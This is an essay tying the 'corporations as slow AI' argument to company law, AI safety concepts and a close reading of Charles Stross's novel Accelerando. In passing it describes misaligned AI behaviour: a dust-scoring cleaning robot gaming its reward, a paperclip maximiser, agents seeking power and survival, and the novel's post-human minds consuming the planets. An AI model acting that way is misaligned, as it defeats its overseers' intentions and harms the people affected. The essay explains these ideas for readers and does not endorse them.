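# Corporations as slow artificial intelligence: the argument and its use in science fiction

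## What the comparison claims and the ideas it rests on

Since about 2010, several writers and researchers have compared corporations with artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that large companies already have the features that worry people about advanced AI. People made them, and they pursue goals, outlast and outperform their members, and are often indifferent to human interests. The best-known wording comes from the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, who called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a 2017 talk. He had earlier imagined self-running companies in his novel *Accelerando* (2005). People who accept most of the comparison draw opposite lessons from it. Understanding their disagreement requires some company law and a few terms from AI safety research.

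### What a corporation is in law

A corporation, or company, is an organisation that the law treats as a single entity, separate from its owners, directors and staff. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017) find in *Foundations of Corporate Law* that business corporations in nearly every economically important country share five features: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, a board of directors and ownership by investors.

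Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. A British company gets it on registration, when, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, it becomes "a legal person in its own right", distinct from the members who own it and the directors who manage it. Much of the practical effect is to protect the company's assets. A shareholder's personal creditors cannot seize them, and a shareholder cannot withdraw part of them at will. Armour and colleagues call this "entity shielding". It is a large part of why a company can carry on when its owners die, quarrel or go bankrupt.

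The standard illustration is *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1896. Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer in Whitechapel, turned his business into a company in 1892. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife and five of his children took one share each, and Salomon held the other 20,001 of the 20,007. The company paid him partly in debentures (loans secured on its assets) worth £10,000. Trade slumped, the company failed, and its unsecured creditors got nothing. The lower courts regarded the company as a front and held Salomon responsible for its debts, but the Lords disagreed. Lord Macnaghten wrote that the company was "at law a different person altogether" from the people who had signed its founding document, even if the same man ran it and took the profits as before.

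Limited liability means that a company's creditors can claim its assets but not the private wealth of its shareholders. Companies existed before limited liability did. Chaplin (2016), in *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England*, dates its adoption as a standard feature of English companies to 1855–6, and shareholders in California remained personally liable until 1931. A shareholder who can lose only the price of the shares has less need to watch the managers and can invest in many companies at once.

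Because shares are transferable, the business continues while its owners change. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which has authority over all but the most fundamental decisions and appoints the officers who do the daily work. Votes and profits normally go to investors in proportion to the capital they put in.

Founders once needed a royal charter or a special act of Parliament to get corporate status. The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1844* let any company that met its conditions get that status through what The National Archives' *Records of the Companies Registration Office* calls "the simple process of registration". The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* let any seven people form a company for any lawful purpose, with or without limited liability. The *Companies Act 2006* lets one person form a company.

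None of this requires the company to have a mind. Armour and colleagues treat legal personality as "merely a handy label" for a bundle of rules about assets, authority and lawsuits. A company's legal personality is therefore no evidence that it thinks or wants anything, so the comparison with AI needs another basis.

### Terms from AI safety

That something else is usually agency. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. A simple example is a chess program, which reads the board and chooses moves in order to win. An optimiser is a process that searches possible actions or designs for those that score highest on some measure. A satnav does this when it compares routes and picks the quickest.

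The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. It would melt down people's cars and hospitals for their metal, without any malice towards the people themselves.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as money, power and survival. An AI that proves theorems and one that runs a port would both do their jobs better with more computers, and neither could continue if somebody switched it off.

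Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. A cleaning robot that earns points for every gram of dust it picks up can score well by tipping the dust out and picking it up again, even though this leaves the floor dirty.

### Three forms of superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that this form does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice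 cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

A company most closely resembles the collective form. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But a company lacks the other two advantages. No number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably could not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did.

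Companies are slow even compared with their own staff. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can step in immediately, but that is one person reacting at human speed. Any procedures and incentives the company contributed may have taken months or years to work out.

Whether a company counts as a collective superintelligence depends on the threshold used. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's threshold as performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains. Existing companies are themselves current systems, so they cannot meet it. Bostrom also allowed that present-day humanity might seem close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene. The label seems to matter less than what companies can and cannot do.

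### The argument in four steps

Writers put the argument in different ways, but most versions contain four claims:

1. Corporations are artificial.
2. They pursue goals.
3. They can do what no member could do alone.
4. Their goals can part from human interests.

Corporations are artificial in the sense that the law creates them. In the Salomon case, Lord Halsbury called the company an "artificial creation of the Legislature". But companies are still made up of people, and *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives several reasons why this limits the analogy. Humans have no division between hardware and software, so a fence that keeps people in may do little to contain a program. A designer also can't easily separate a person into cognitive modules. On this view, human organisations may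 be one kind of superhuman intelligence and still be a poor guide to other kinds.

It is harder to establish that corporations have goals. Company law lends some support, since it tends to give votes and profits to those who supply capital, which pushes boards towards financial returns. But Armour and colleagues see most of corporate law as a response to conflicts between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and the others, and between shareholders and the firm's creditors and employees. An organisation with so much conflict may pursue any one goal only roughly. A sceptic can go further and say that only the people involved have goals. The opposing view is that some companies are group agents, with beliefs and goals of their own that nobody could simply infer from those of their members.

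The evidence about ability is better. AI Impacts points out that a hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one person in it could. Some of the gain is simple addition, as when ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. Specialisation adds more, and so does teaching, because it is usually easier to learn a task from a colleague than to work it out afresh. Groups also correct errors. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, the groups mostly discarded wrong suggestions, which someone other than the proposer had rejected. Extra members do not always help. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of four did no better than pairs at a version of twenty questions. Both experiments used small groups working on puzzles, so they are weak evidence about a firm with a hundred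 thousand staff, and the example of the smartphone is probably a stronger argument.

Limited liability shows how a company's goals can diverge from human interests. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest. A passer-by injured by the company's negligence had no chance to negotiate terms, and if the damage exceeds the company's assets, the victim cannot recover the rest from its shareholders. A company that considered only its shareholders' returns would therefore have a reason to take risks when other people would bear the losses. Armour and colleagues doubt that limited liability towards such victims is necessary to the corporate form, or even socially valuable. The four claims do not establish how often companies take such risks or how serious the harm is.

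### Three conclusions

Each conclusion people draw from the four claims needs a further assumption, so someone could accept all four and still not know what to fear.

Some people call corporations superintelligences "with the implication that corporations are the real threat", according to a reader's comment under the AI Impacts article, which rejects the idea. That conclusion holds only if AI will not go far beyond what companies can do. AISafety.info expects that it will, arguing that AI systems could one day combine large numbers with speed and exceptional quality of thought, a challenge people have never faced in dealing with companies.

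Others conclude that fear of AI is misplaced. Some of them point out that humanity has lived with powerful artificial agents for a long time and survived them. That is reassuring only if whatever has restrained companies would also restrain software. One obvious restraint is that companies depend on human staff who can refuse or resign, and software might not. Others argue that people who describe a ruthless AI are really describing the companies they know. This may explain where the fear came from, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken.

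The remaining conclusion is that AI is dangerous for the same reasons that companies are. If organisations made of people and subject to law can come to act against human interests, then a faster system with no people in it might do so too. This argument uses the company as a precedent, so it is only as strong as the resemblance between companies and AI in the features that cause the harm. AI Impacts asks, but does not answer, how similar controlling institutions is to aligning AI, and whether any method of control keeps working as a group becomes more intelligent.

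### Hobbes and Wiener

The idea of an organisation as an artificial being is much older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes begins the *Introduction* to *Leviathan* (1651) with automata, "engines that move themselves by springs and wheels", and asks why they should not count as having artificial life. He then describes the state as "an artificial man", larger and stronger than the natural one. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment its nerves, counsellors its memory, and laws its artificial reason and will. Human beings are both its material and its maker. Hobbes was writing about states, not trading companies, but his artificial man is already a constructed thing with a purpose (the people's safety) and more strength than any of its members. He did not present it as a threat to those members, who make it for their own protection. The dangers he lists are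 sedition, which is its sickness, and civil war, which is its death.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the term cybernetics for the science of control and communication in animals and machines, protested in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. In the revised edition of 1954, he described bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that if an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little what the cogs are made of. The danger he described is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum from his son's employer, as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener thought that a decision-making machine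 that cannot learn would be just as literal, and that one that can learn might not decide as people would have. He considered organisations as dangerous as machines in both respects. The Dominican friar Père Dubarle, reviewing Wiener's earlier book *Cybernetics* in 1948, had imagined a machine for governing and feared a world state beside which Hobbes's Leviathan was "nothing but a pleasant joke". Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of people by itself. He worried instead that a group of people might use it to control everyone else, or might govern by political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

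## The self-running companies in Accelerando

Stross's *Accelerando* follows three generations of one family through a century in which machines surpass human intelligence. It consists of nine linked stories that *Asimov's Science Fiction* magazine published between June 2001 and December 2004. Ace Books published the novel on 5 July 2005, and it won the Locus Award for best science-fiction novel the following year.

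Stross studied pharmacy and then computer science, and worked as a technical author and programmer until 2000. In a 2005 Locus interview, *Charles Stross*, he said that *Accelerando* began as a single story, "Lobsters", and that he was halfway through a sequel when he thought of writing nine. He said the novel differs from the magazine versions by about 10%. Posting online as cstross in 2026, he said he wrote "Lobsters" in 1998, so the first automated companies in the book probably date from the dot-com boom.

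Some readers interested in AI safety treat the novel as a rough forecast. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a forum post, recommends it as a detailed picture of AI advancing gradually while something like a regular economy keeps running, but calls this course unlikely and the story too optimistic. Stross objects to calling the book optimistic about technology, since by the end humanity survives only as simulations.

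The automated companies first appear in a news item in chapter 1. In Stross's story, the US government has split up Microsoft, and the resulting firms have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership so quickly that tax demands arrive after the companies they name have ceased to exist. These firms still have human staff, who keep writing the same software at the same desks in Mumbai, but the companies in the next chapter have none.

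### A network with no people in it

Stross's *Troubadour* (2005), the novel's second chapter, is about Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away and lives on gifts from people who have profited from them. He and Pamela, who works for the US tax authority, are divorcing, and she wants a settlement as well as back taxes. Her lawyer, Alan Glashwiecz, phones Manfred to ask whether he is a director of agalmic.holdings.root.184.97.AB5. Manfred looks the company up and finds that he is only a technical contractor. Its president, secretary and chair are three other companies with similar names, which own all its shares in equal parts. Its regulations are written in the programming language Python.

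The first word of the name hints at Manfred's politics. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, traces the word to an essay by Robert Levin, who defined agalmics as the study and practice of producing and allocating goods that are not scarce. Levin's example is free software. A programmer who gives away code gets users who report its faults, and the users get the program, so both benefit.

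Each company in the network has three directors, all of them companies, and is itself a director of three others. More than 16,000 exist when the reader first learns the number, and more are added daily. Every company runs a script and takes instructions from its directors, including orders to pass instructions on to the companies it directs. Some of the companies hold patents that Manfred would normally have given to a foundation. Others do no trade and exist only to fill board seats. A single piece of software, which Stross calls a "company-operating framework", files the accounts and votes in new directors for all of them. Those that trade use ordinary online trading services.

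Orders would spread quickly through such a network. A company can reach three others in one step and at most nine more in the second, so an order that starts at one company needs at least nine steps to reach 16,000. By the end of the chapter there are over a million companies, but the minimum is still only thirteen steps. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because each company gets messages from three directors and many messages would overlap.

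The description is not quite consistent. If every company has three directors, no company can be at the top, yet Manfred later sells what he calls the root of the planning tree. Either the root is an exception or the tree represents something other than directorships.

Stross compares the companies to cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next turn if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Although the rule involves only a cell and its neighbours, it produces patterns that crawl across the grid, and enthusiasts have built working computers out of them. In Manfred's network, a company's neighbours are its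 directors and the companies it directs. No company has a plan for the whole network, whose overall behaviour emerges from the messages the companies send each other.

The comparison is loose, since Manfred's network has a chain of command and a central office, unlike the Game of Life. But it helps explain why Manfred rants to his new lover, Annette, about "Turing-completeness as an attribute of company law". A system of rules is Turing-complete if someone could use it to carry out any computation that a computer can. Manfred seems to think that the rules by which companies own, appoint and instruct one another are Turing-complete, so a lawyer with enough companies could run a program on them.

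### Planning inside a market

Manfred wants to use the companies for central planning. They trade with the outside world like other firms, but among themselves they work out where resources should go, as a state planning office would. He announces that his system will connect smoothly to outside markets and outperform them. He is doing this partly to annoy the Chicago School, economists known for defending free markets.

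Economists had argued about this since the 1920s. Ludwig von Mises held that a socialist state could not plan rationally, because without a market, steel, land and machines would have no prices, and planners could not tell whether a bridge was worth the steel. Friedrich Hayek added that knowledge of local conditions is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together. Some socialists replied that planners could do the same job by calculation.

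At least one of the novel's first readers already knew the argument. Stross thanks the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod for commenting on early drafts, and MacLeod recalled in a response published by Crooked Timber (2015) that he had been puzzling over the problem since the 1970s. Socialist versions of it, by Alec Nove and Geoff Hodgson, had helped him make sense of the fall of the Soviet bloc.

Manfred's design avoids part of Mises's objection. His planned economy sits inside a market economy, so it can take its prices from outside. Large firms already do something similar when head office allocates money and staff by instruction while the firm buys and sells at market prices. But the network would have fewer outside prices to use as it took over more of the economy, so it seems more convincing as a very large company than as a replacement for the market.

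The calculation required may also be too large to do in practice. Gianni Vittoria, the Italian politician to whom Manfred offers the system, thinks that computers have been able to allocate resources without a market since the 1980s, but only "in principle". Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines what computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, means for socialist planning. One of Manfred's examples, the knapsack problem, illustrates the difficulty. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Thirty items allow more than a billion different sets, and each extra item doubles the number. Good methods avoid checking every set, but an economy has millions of products.

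Marszalski considers the planning system "more of a thought exercise than a viable alternative" to the story's market economies, and notes that Manfred soon abandons it. This is fair to the planning system, but Manfred keeps the companies and finds another use for them.

### Death by lawsuit

The morning after a night out in Paris, Manfred discovers that people have sued half of his companies in the past 22 hours. There had been no such suits in the previous six months. New ones are arriving every sixteen seconds, which is 5,400 a day. He expects another day of this to overwhelm him, and a week of it, or 37,800 suits, to overwhelm every court in the United States. (The figures are a little off. At that rate, 22 hours would bring 4,950 suits, too few to hit 8,000 companies unless some suits named several.)

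Most of the claims are nonsense. Some allege patent infringement, but about a third of the companies they target only direct other companies and do nothing the public could see. Others allege unfair dismissal or age discrimination by companies that have never had an employee. One plaintiff blames a company for orbital mind-control lasers that make a chihuahua bark.

Glashwiecz turns out to be responsible for the lawsuits. One of his interns thought of copying a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that real visitors cannot get through. The lawsuits don't need merit, because each one requires a reply.

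The attack exploits legal personality, since every company Manfred adds to the network is another defendant for Glashwiecz to sue. Software makes it easy both to register the companies and to file suits against them. The network can't respond to a suit by itself, so its software flags the suit and passes the notice up the tree until a human deals with it.

When Manfred tells Annette, a manager at the rocket company Arianespace, that he doesn't need a manager, she answers that his companies do. She points out that even the Soviets kept the managers when they got rid of the capitalists. Manfred admits that somebody has to run things, preferably somebody who has worked for a multinational, and offers her the job. From then on the companies have a boss but no staff, so they are not fully autonomous.

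### Gianni's objection

Manfred takes the system to Rome, hoping that the Italian Communist Party will adopt it. Gianni, a former economics minister and former professor of Marxist economics, calls the design elegant and thinks that Lenin's heirs would have been awestruck, but he turns it down because "it is not human".

Gianni asks why markets survive if computers could do better. He thinks that markets give people "the illusion of free will", whereas a command economy has to give orders, and people hate being forced to do things even when the things are good for them. Manfred protests that his system decides only where supplies go and tells nobody what to produce. Gianni replies that it is still an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach decisions, whether it works forwards from the available supplies to their destinations or backwards from the desired output to what has to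 happen first. People end up living by its conclusions. He has no objection to companies without people in them, but they "must not direct the activities of human beings".

Gianni seems to have the stronger argument here. A factory without steel cannot make cars, whatever its workers want, so a system that controls supplies also controls much of what people can produce. Manfred could answer that a high price for steel has the same effect, and he says roughly that: "But the market itself is an abstract machine!" He adds that it is a bad one, and asks how long it will go on oppressing people.

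Canavan (2015), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, makes much the same point about Cold War science fiction. Its writers often portrayed the planned economy as a giant computer that nobody could control or hold to account. Canavan observes that the description fits the free market equally well, and that Hayek nearly conceded this. Hayek wrote in 1945 that the dispute was over whether one central authority or many separate individuals should do the planning. He had already credited many of humanity's greatest achievements to processes in which each person plays a part that he can never fully understand. For Canavan, the main difference is that the Soviet machine was meant, at least in name, to provide for human welfare.

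A defender of markets would say that this leaves out the choices people make within them, such as trying another firm if they dislike the wages at one, or opening a bakery without a planner's permission. Gianni can't make this defence, because he has already called the freedom of the market an illusion. On his account, a market's advantage over Manfred's network is mostly how it feels to the people inside it. That may still be a good reason to prefer a market, but a much weaker one than his talk of enslavement suggests.

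Stross's own view at the time was closer to Manfred's. He told Locus in 2005 that the world had in effect "a planetary government that's running on autopilot", meaning treaty law and the rules of global free trade. He complained that nobody was in control and that people had nobody to turn to when things went wrong. Manfred objects to the market mainly because it is wasteful, whereas Stross objected that it answers to no one. Gianni could make the same objection to the network.

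Economists and their critics have had a similar debate outside fiction. Cottrell and Cockshott have argued that computers could plan a socialist economy. An article on the economics website Econlib responds that it matters more whether anyone should do this, even if it worked, and whether the result would be "liberating or enslaving".

Gianni's solution is to avoid the choice. He expects annual growth of more than 20%, at which an economy doubles in under four years. A society getting rich that fast can tolerate the waste of markets until money stops mattering much. He would rather take goods out of the economy than plan their distribution, and gives the example of air, which nobody pays for. He then suggests something else Manfred could do with the companies.

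### A million companies and a stolen record collection

The second use of the network involves the rights to recordings by Janis Joplin, the Doors and other dead or defunct artists. Manfred acquired these rights when the big record companies went bankrupt, intending to release the recordings to the public. The Copyright Control Association of America, now a front for Russian gangsters, wants the rights back and has already sent armed men to threaten him.

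Manfred arranges for all his pursuers to meet in Annette's flat. When Pamela and Glashwiecz arrive, they learn that three hours earlier Manfred sold a controlling interest in the root company to Athene Accelerants, a venture capital firm in Maastricht. Athene belongs to a shell company owned by the Italian Communist Party's pension trust. Annette is the root company's chief operations officer. Anyone who keeps suing the network will be interfering in the finances of an Italian party of government, and Manfred threatens to set the Italian parliament on Glashwiecz if the lawsuits continue.

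Manfred then tells the gangsters that he has signed the music rights over to the network, which now has 1,048,575 companies, and that each company passes a right on after about 50 milliseconds. He has given Pamela his share of the profits, which is worth more than a billion dollars on paper. But she controls nothing and can sell the music only through the gangsters, who consider it theirs. Manfred leaves them to argue.

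Stross does not explain the number of companies, which is 2²⁰ − 1. It is the largest number that twenty binary digits can represent, and probably a programmer's joke. The network grows to that size from 16,000 companies in about six doublings, all within days.

A right that moves every 50 milliseconds changes hands 1,728,000 times a day. It would take about 14.6 hours to visit each of the 1,048,575 companies once. If each move were random, reaching them all would take almost nine days on average, because more and more moves would land on companies that had already held the right. If a judge ordered one company to hand over a Joplin song, the right to it would move to another company within 50 milliseconds.

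This would defeat a court that insisted on pursuing one company at a time. A court might instead order whoever runs the operating framework to stop the transfers, or treat the million companies as one. Glashwiecz already calls them "ridiculous shell companies", much as the lower courts regarded Aron Salomon's boot business as a front. The trick works only if judges follow the House of Lords in Salomon's case and treat each company as a separate entity, and only if some country would register such companies.

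Manfred does not rely on it for long. He has already copied all the music to anonymous public networks, where he expects people to pirate it freely, and the companies will grant a free licence to anyone who asks until the gangsters work out how to hack them. He tells Annette that he has turned a planning system into a firewall. Protecting the music is also a rehearsal for protecting working AIs and uploaded human minds, which will need a defence against lawsuits once they exist. Gianni has pointed out that a network like this one could provide it.

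### What in the network is intelligent

The network is an optimiser in the sense introduced earlier, because it searches for good ways to allocate resources, and it may do this better than any person could. The case for calling it an agent is weaker. It takes in information and acts on it, but Manfred chose its goal, and when that goal no longer suits him, he replaces central planning with copyright defence within days. Nothing in the chapter suggests that the companies resist the change or would have preferred to go on planning. They don't try to avoid being sold, either, or respond to a threat to their existence before a human notices it.

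Manfred's "metacortex", a cloud of software that surrounds him online and does part of his thinking, behaves much more like an agent. While he sleeps, it works on his brain to cure him of his attachment to Pamela, because that will make the divorce easier. Nothing suggests that he has to direct this work.

Minds and legal rights are also separate in these early chapters. In "Lobsters", Manfred gets a phone call from an artificial intelligence that turns out to be a group of uploaded lobsters. They fear copyright law, and explain that a human need not worry that a cereal company will repossess his intestine for digesting unlicensed food. The lobsters can think and bargain, but as software they risk being someone's property. Manfred's companies can own things and go to court, but there is no reason to believe that any of them thinks. Gianni's plan to shelter AIs behind companies would combine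 minds with legal rights.

The network therefore gives little support to the claim that companies are already minds. It better illustrates what software could do with legal personality. It also lacks the restraint that human staff place on ordinary companies, since nobody in Manfred's companies can refuse an order or resign. Only the designer, who can rewrite the scripts, and the owner, who can sell the root, remain in control, so the safety of the arrangement depends almost entirely on who those people are. Manfred sells to a party he sympathises with, but the gangsters would presumably have been willing to buy too.

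Stross comes closest to his later argument in a passing joke about ordinary companies. The management of Luton airport has hung dozens of toy Santas and elves from the ceiling for Christmas, and the toys' mechanical feet twitch as if they were dying. A mother hurries her upset children past. Manfred reflects that "increasingly automated corporations don't understand mortality" because they are immortal, and that this handicaps them in dealing with "the humans they graze on". He decides that somebody will have to do something about it sooner or later.

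## What companies become later in Accelerando

### A company that owns a child

Manfred and Pamela's daughter, Amber, decides to run away when she is eight. Pamela is raising her as an ordinary American child and takes her to a different church every few weeks. Manfred can't help, because Pamela has a restraining order against him. Pamela forgot to get one against Annette, so Annette sends Amber a birthday present: a 3D printer, half a ream of legal documents and a robot cat called Aineko.

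The documents describe a limited company in Yemen whose only purpose is to own slaves. In the novel's version of Yemeni law, slavery is a kind of debt: the owner has a claim on the slave's future work, and the interest grows faster than anyone could pay it. Stross sets out the scheme in some detail:

1. Amber sells herself to the company, which becomes legally responsible for her actions and her upkeep. Pamela loses her authority as a parent.
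2. Other companies, whose constitutions are programs that can rewrite themselves, form a shell around the slavery contract.
3. A trust fund stands behind these companies, with Amber as its main beneficiary.
4. The trust protects the company from takeovers until Amber grows up. She then gets full control and can cancel the contract.

Amber later explains that the company can legally tell her what to do, but "the shell company is set to take my orders", so in practice she obeys herself. Aron Salomon was his company's manager, main shareholder and creditor at once, and Amber adds the role of property. Although an eight-year-old can't be her own guardian, she can control a legal person that is allowed to own her.

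Manfred designed these companies, as he did his earlier network of a million. The cat tells Amber that he built them specifically to get her away from her mother. Amber, his client, has software agents with access to whole libraries of international trade law, but she still finds the papers baffling. The cat's own instructions include a warning not to trust it, but she takes its advice and signs after getting the gist.

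The cat persuades Amber to skip Paris, where Manfred lives, and join a mining expedition to Jupiter, because "in space, no one can serve a writ on you". A group called the Franklins leads the expedition. The sixteen on the ship lend parts of their brains to run the partly preserved mind of Bob Franklin, a dead investor. Their leader, Monica, at one point asks whether Amber would like her to be Bob. Bob is closer to a group agent than anything in Manfred's network, although his opinions seem to be mostly the ones he had when he was alive.

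Amber may not be as free as she thinks. The company has freed her from her mother, but she has become a worker whose employer controls most of her future. At eleven, she owes several million euros and expects to spend many years in Jupiter orbit working off the debt. The narrator says only that this is "not exactly slavery". The children on the ship work twelve-hour days, and the expedition prefers them to adults because they use less air and food. They will all be rich if they stay until their share options mature.

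### From a company to a kingdom

Pamela soon finds the scheme's weak point, its dependence on the law of one country. She converts to Shia Islam, which under Yemeni law makes her daughter Amber a Muslim too. In the novel, it is legally doubtful whether anyone can own a Muslim, and the law makes the local imam responsible for Amber's welfare. The only imam beyond Mars is Sadeq Khurasani, an Iranian engineer and junior judge who lives alone in a small space station.

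Amber finds that each of her options returns her to Pamela's control. If she renounces Islam, the slavery contract ends and Pamela is her guardian again. The same happens if she argues that the contract was never valid because she signed it in the United States, where slavery is illegal. If she accepts the imam's authority, Pamela gets to choose her chaperone.

Amber escapes by leaving every existing jurisdiction. She lands on an asteroid about half a kilometre long with a borrowed printer, which builds more printers. About seven months later, she is queen of a state called the Ring Imperium. Sadeq eventually rules that Pamela's "motive is polluted", but by then he can't see how he could have enforced a ruling against Amber.

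The new state sells law. Ships take months to cross the space around Jupiter, while messages take seconds or minutes, so miners and traders want a nearby court whose rules suit them. Amber tells Sadeq that she can't sell justice but can sell "participation in a just system". Her original trick of using a company as a legal shield worked only where courts recognised the company, and she was safe only after she controlled the court.

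### Trial by combat

A few years later, copies of Amber and 62 others are travelling to another star as software, in a ship the size of a drink can. They are heading for a router, an alien device that connects to a galaxy-wide communications network. Glashwiecz, the lawyer who once tried to overwhelm Manfred with lawsuits, sends a copy of himself after them to sue Amber for everything she owns.

Stross pokes fun at the legal profession through the lawyer Glashwiecz, who has turned himself into a fairly unhappy company called Glashwiecz and Selves. The Glashwiecz who arrives is a younger self whom the older one brought back to life and hired as a junior partner, with share options that take five years to mature. When the younger one woke, seventeen years after his defeat in Paris, Manfred's strange methods had become standard business practice.

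Amber's law settles company disputes by combat, here a trading contest. Her champion, Pierre, has to do better business with the aliens than Glashwiecz. She argues that it makes no sense to judge companies by rules meant for people when "most companies are now software abstractions of business models". In her view, society gains more from companies that trade well than from those that sue well, so the law should favour the better trader.

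This rule deals neatly with nuisance lawsuits, but it also selects for companies that compete well. Glashwiecz, who has every reason to complain, predicts that it will cripple Amber's society if she keeps it for long, though he admits it is a big advantage in the short run. Later events suggest he is at least partly right. The contest ends when Glashwiecz tries to make a private deal with the Wunch, a group of visiting aliens, and one of them eats him. The alien then takes on Pamela's shape and attacks Pierre, shouting for equity and a seat on the board.

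Back in the solar system, companies have changed more than Amber's remark implies. The narrator reports that capitalism and communism are both obsolete: "Companies are alive, and dead people may live again, too." Stross only hints at how this happened. He mentions half-breeds of human and corporation, "slyly self-aware financial instruments", and groups of people whose efforts to optimise themselves have left them as zombies. Companies seem to have acquired minds while people made themselves more like companies, rather than through any single invention.

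### What lies behind the router

The travellers expect to find advanced civilisations on the network, but the Wunch appear to be scavengers using tools that cleverer beings left behind. Pierre learns from the traffic that each of the router's connections carries an enormous amount of data but is still far too narrow for the minds at either end. He says travelling through one would be like trying to download yourself into a fruit fly. Very advanced minds therefore stay at home, which he thinks may explain why none has ever visited Earth. The network also has at least two currencies of its own, and both lose value with distance.

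Amber goes through anyway. She wakes in a simulated bedroom, where a ghostly voice tells her that she is about 80,000 light-years from Earth and has been dead for nearly a third of a million years. Her hosts treat arriving minds as currency. Stross writes that they banked her on arrival "against future options trades in human species futures". An option is a right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, so they were holding Amber as an asset that might gain value. Humans are scarce there, and she is almost the only one in the public archives.

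Amber has now been property twice, under much the same legal idea, but this time she has almost no protection. When she was eight, a company owned her, but she controlled it through a trust. Here she has no trust and no court, and she needs permission even to change the furniture.

Amber's hosts have revived her because an alien is loose in the zone where they deal with outsiders. It is misusing the signs and structures that make trade possible, and they fear that it will cut them off from the network. If she kills it, they will give her a line of credit and send her home. The alien is the Slug, named for its appearance. The travellers instead bargain with it and take it home. The book describes it as a creature of finance, an alien corporation with a mind, and quite possibly a swindle.

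The Slug is the novel's most literal example of a company as a mind, and it may be a fraud. This fits the setting, because if companies can evolve, some will presumably evolve into parasites. Trade between strangers depends on signals that each side can trust, such as a signature or a share certificate, and a clever enough forger can live off that trust without producing anything.

The novel uses the journey to show that a civilisation eventually turns all the matter it can reach into computers. Its members crowd around their star, where communication is fast, and compete for what is left. In time the competition produces something that makes them obsolete. The travellers return to find the same process under way at home.

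### Economics 2.0

The solar system's new economic system is called Economics 2.0. Money puts one step between the things people exchange. A baker, for example, sells bread for cash and spends the cash on shoes. Options and similar contracts add more steps. Economics 2.0 replaces money and these contracts with detailed models of what each trader wants and how each would experience the result.

A house sale roughly illustrates the difference. The seller may love the garden, dread the move and need to leave by June, but the buyer sees only an asking price. Under Economics 2.0, the deal would take into account the feelings and needs of both sides, and of everyone else whose plans the sale might affect. In Hayek's account, prices bring together people's scattered knowledge, but a system that can read that knowledge directly no longer needs them. Manfred's planning network is crude by comparison,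 and Gianni's complaint that people would end up living by a machine's conclusions applies even more strongly.

Ownership probably also means much less in such a system. An owner can normally refuse to sell, or bluff about the lowest price they would take. But bluffing doesn't really work against a trader who can calculate the owner's desires, and a refusal matters little if the trader can predict exactly what would change the owner's mind.

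Ordinary people can't take part in Economics 2.0 because their minds are too slow and have the wrong form. By this point Stross has given every living human a billion software agents, and most of the system's thinking happens outside anyone's head. Becoming software isn't enough to join. Amber admits during the voyage that she and her crew are "emulations, not native AIs", who still need imaginary bodies and rooms to stay comfortable. To take part, a person would have to alter their mind so deeply that little of what made it human would remain, and they might not survive the change to enjoy the profits. The zombies of the earlier chapter probably foreshadow this.

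### The Vile Offspring

The remaining humans call the minds that run this economy the Vile Offspring. They are loosely humanity's descendants, and their ancestors include altered people, software agents and living financial instruments. It would be hard to tell which of them began as companies.

These later companies dismantle the inner solar system for its material. When Amber first reaches Jupiter, matter that can store or process information is already valuable, while plain mass, such as gold, is losing its value. By that standard, a planet is mostly waste. Robots turn Mercury into solar-powered computers first, then the other inner planets, with Earth last. According to Stross, the planets' matter could house as many minds as a galaxy with ten billion people around every star, or about 10²¹ minds if the galaxy has a hundred billion stars.

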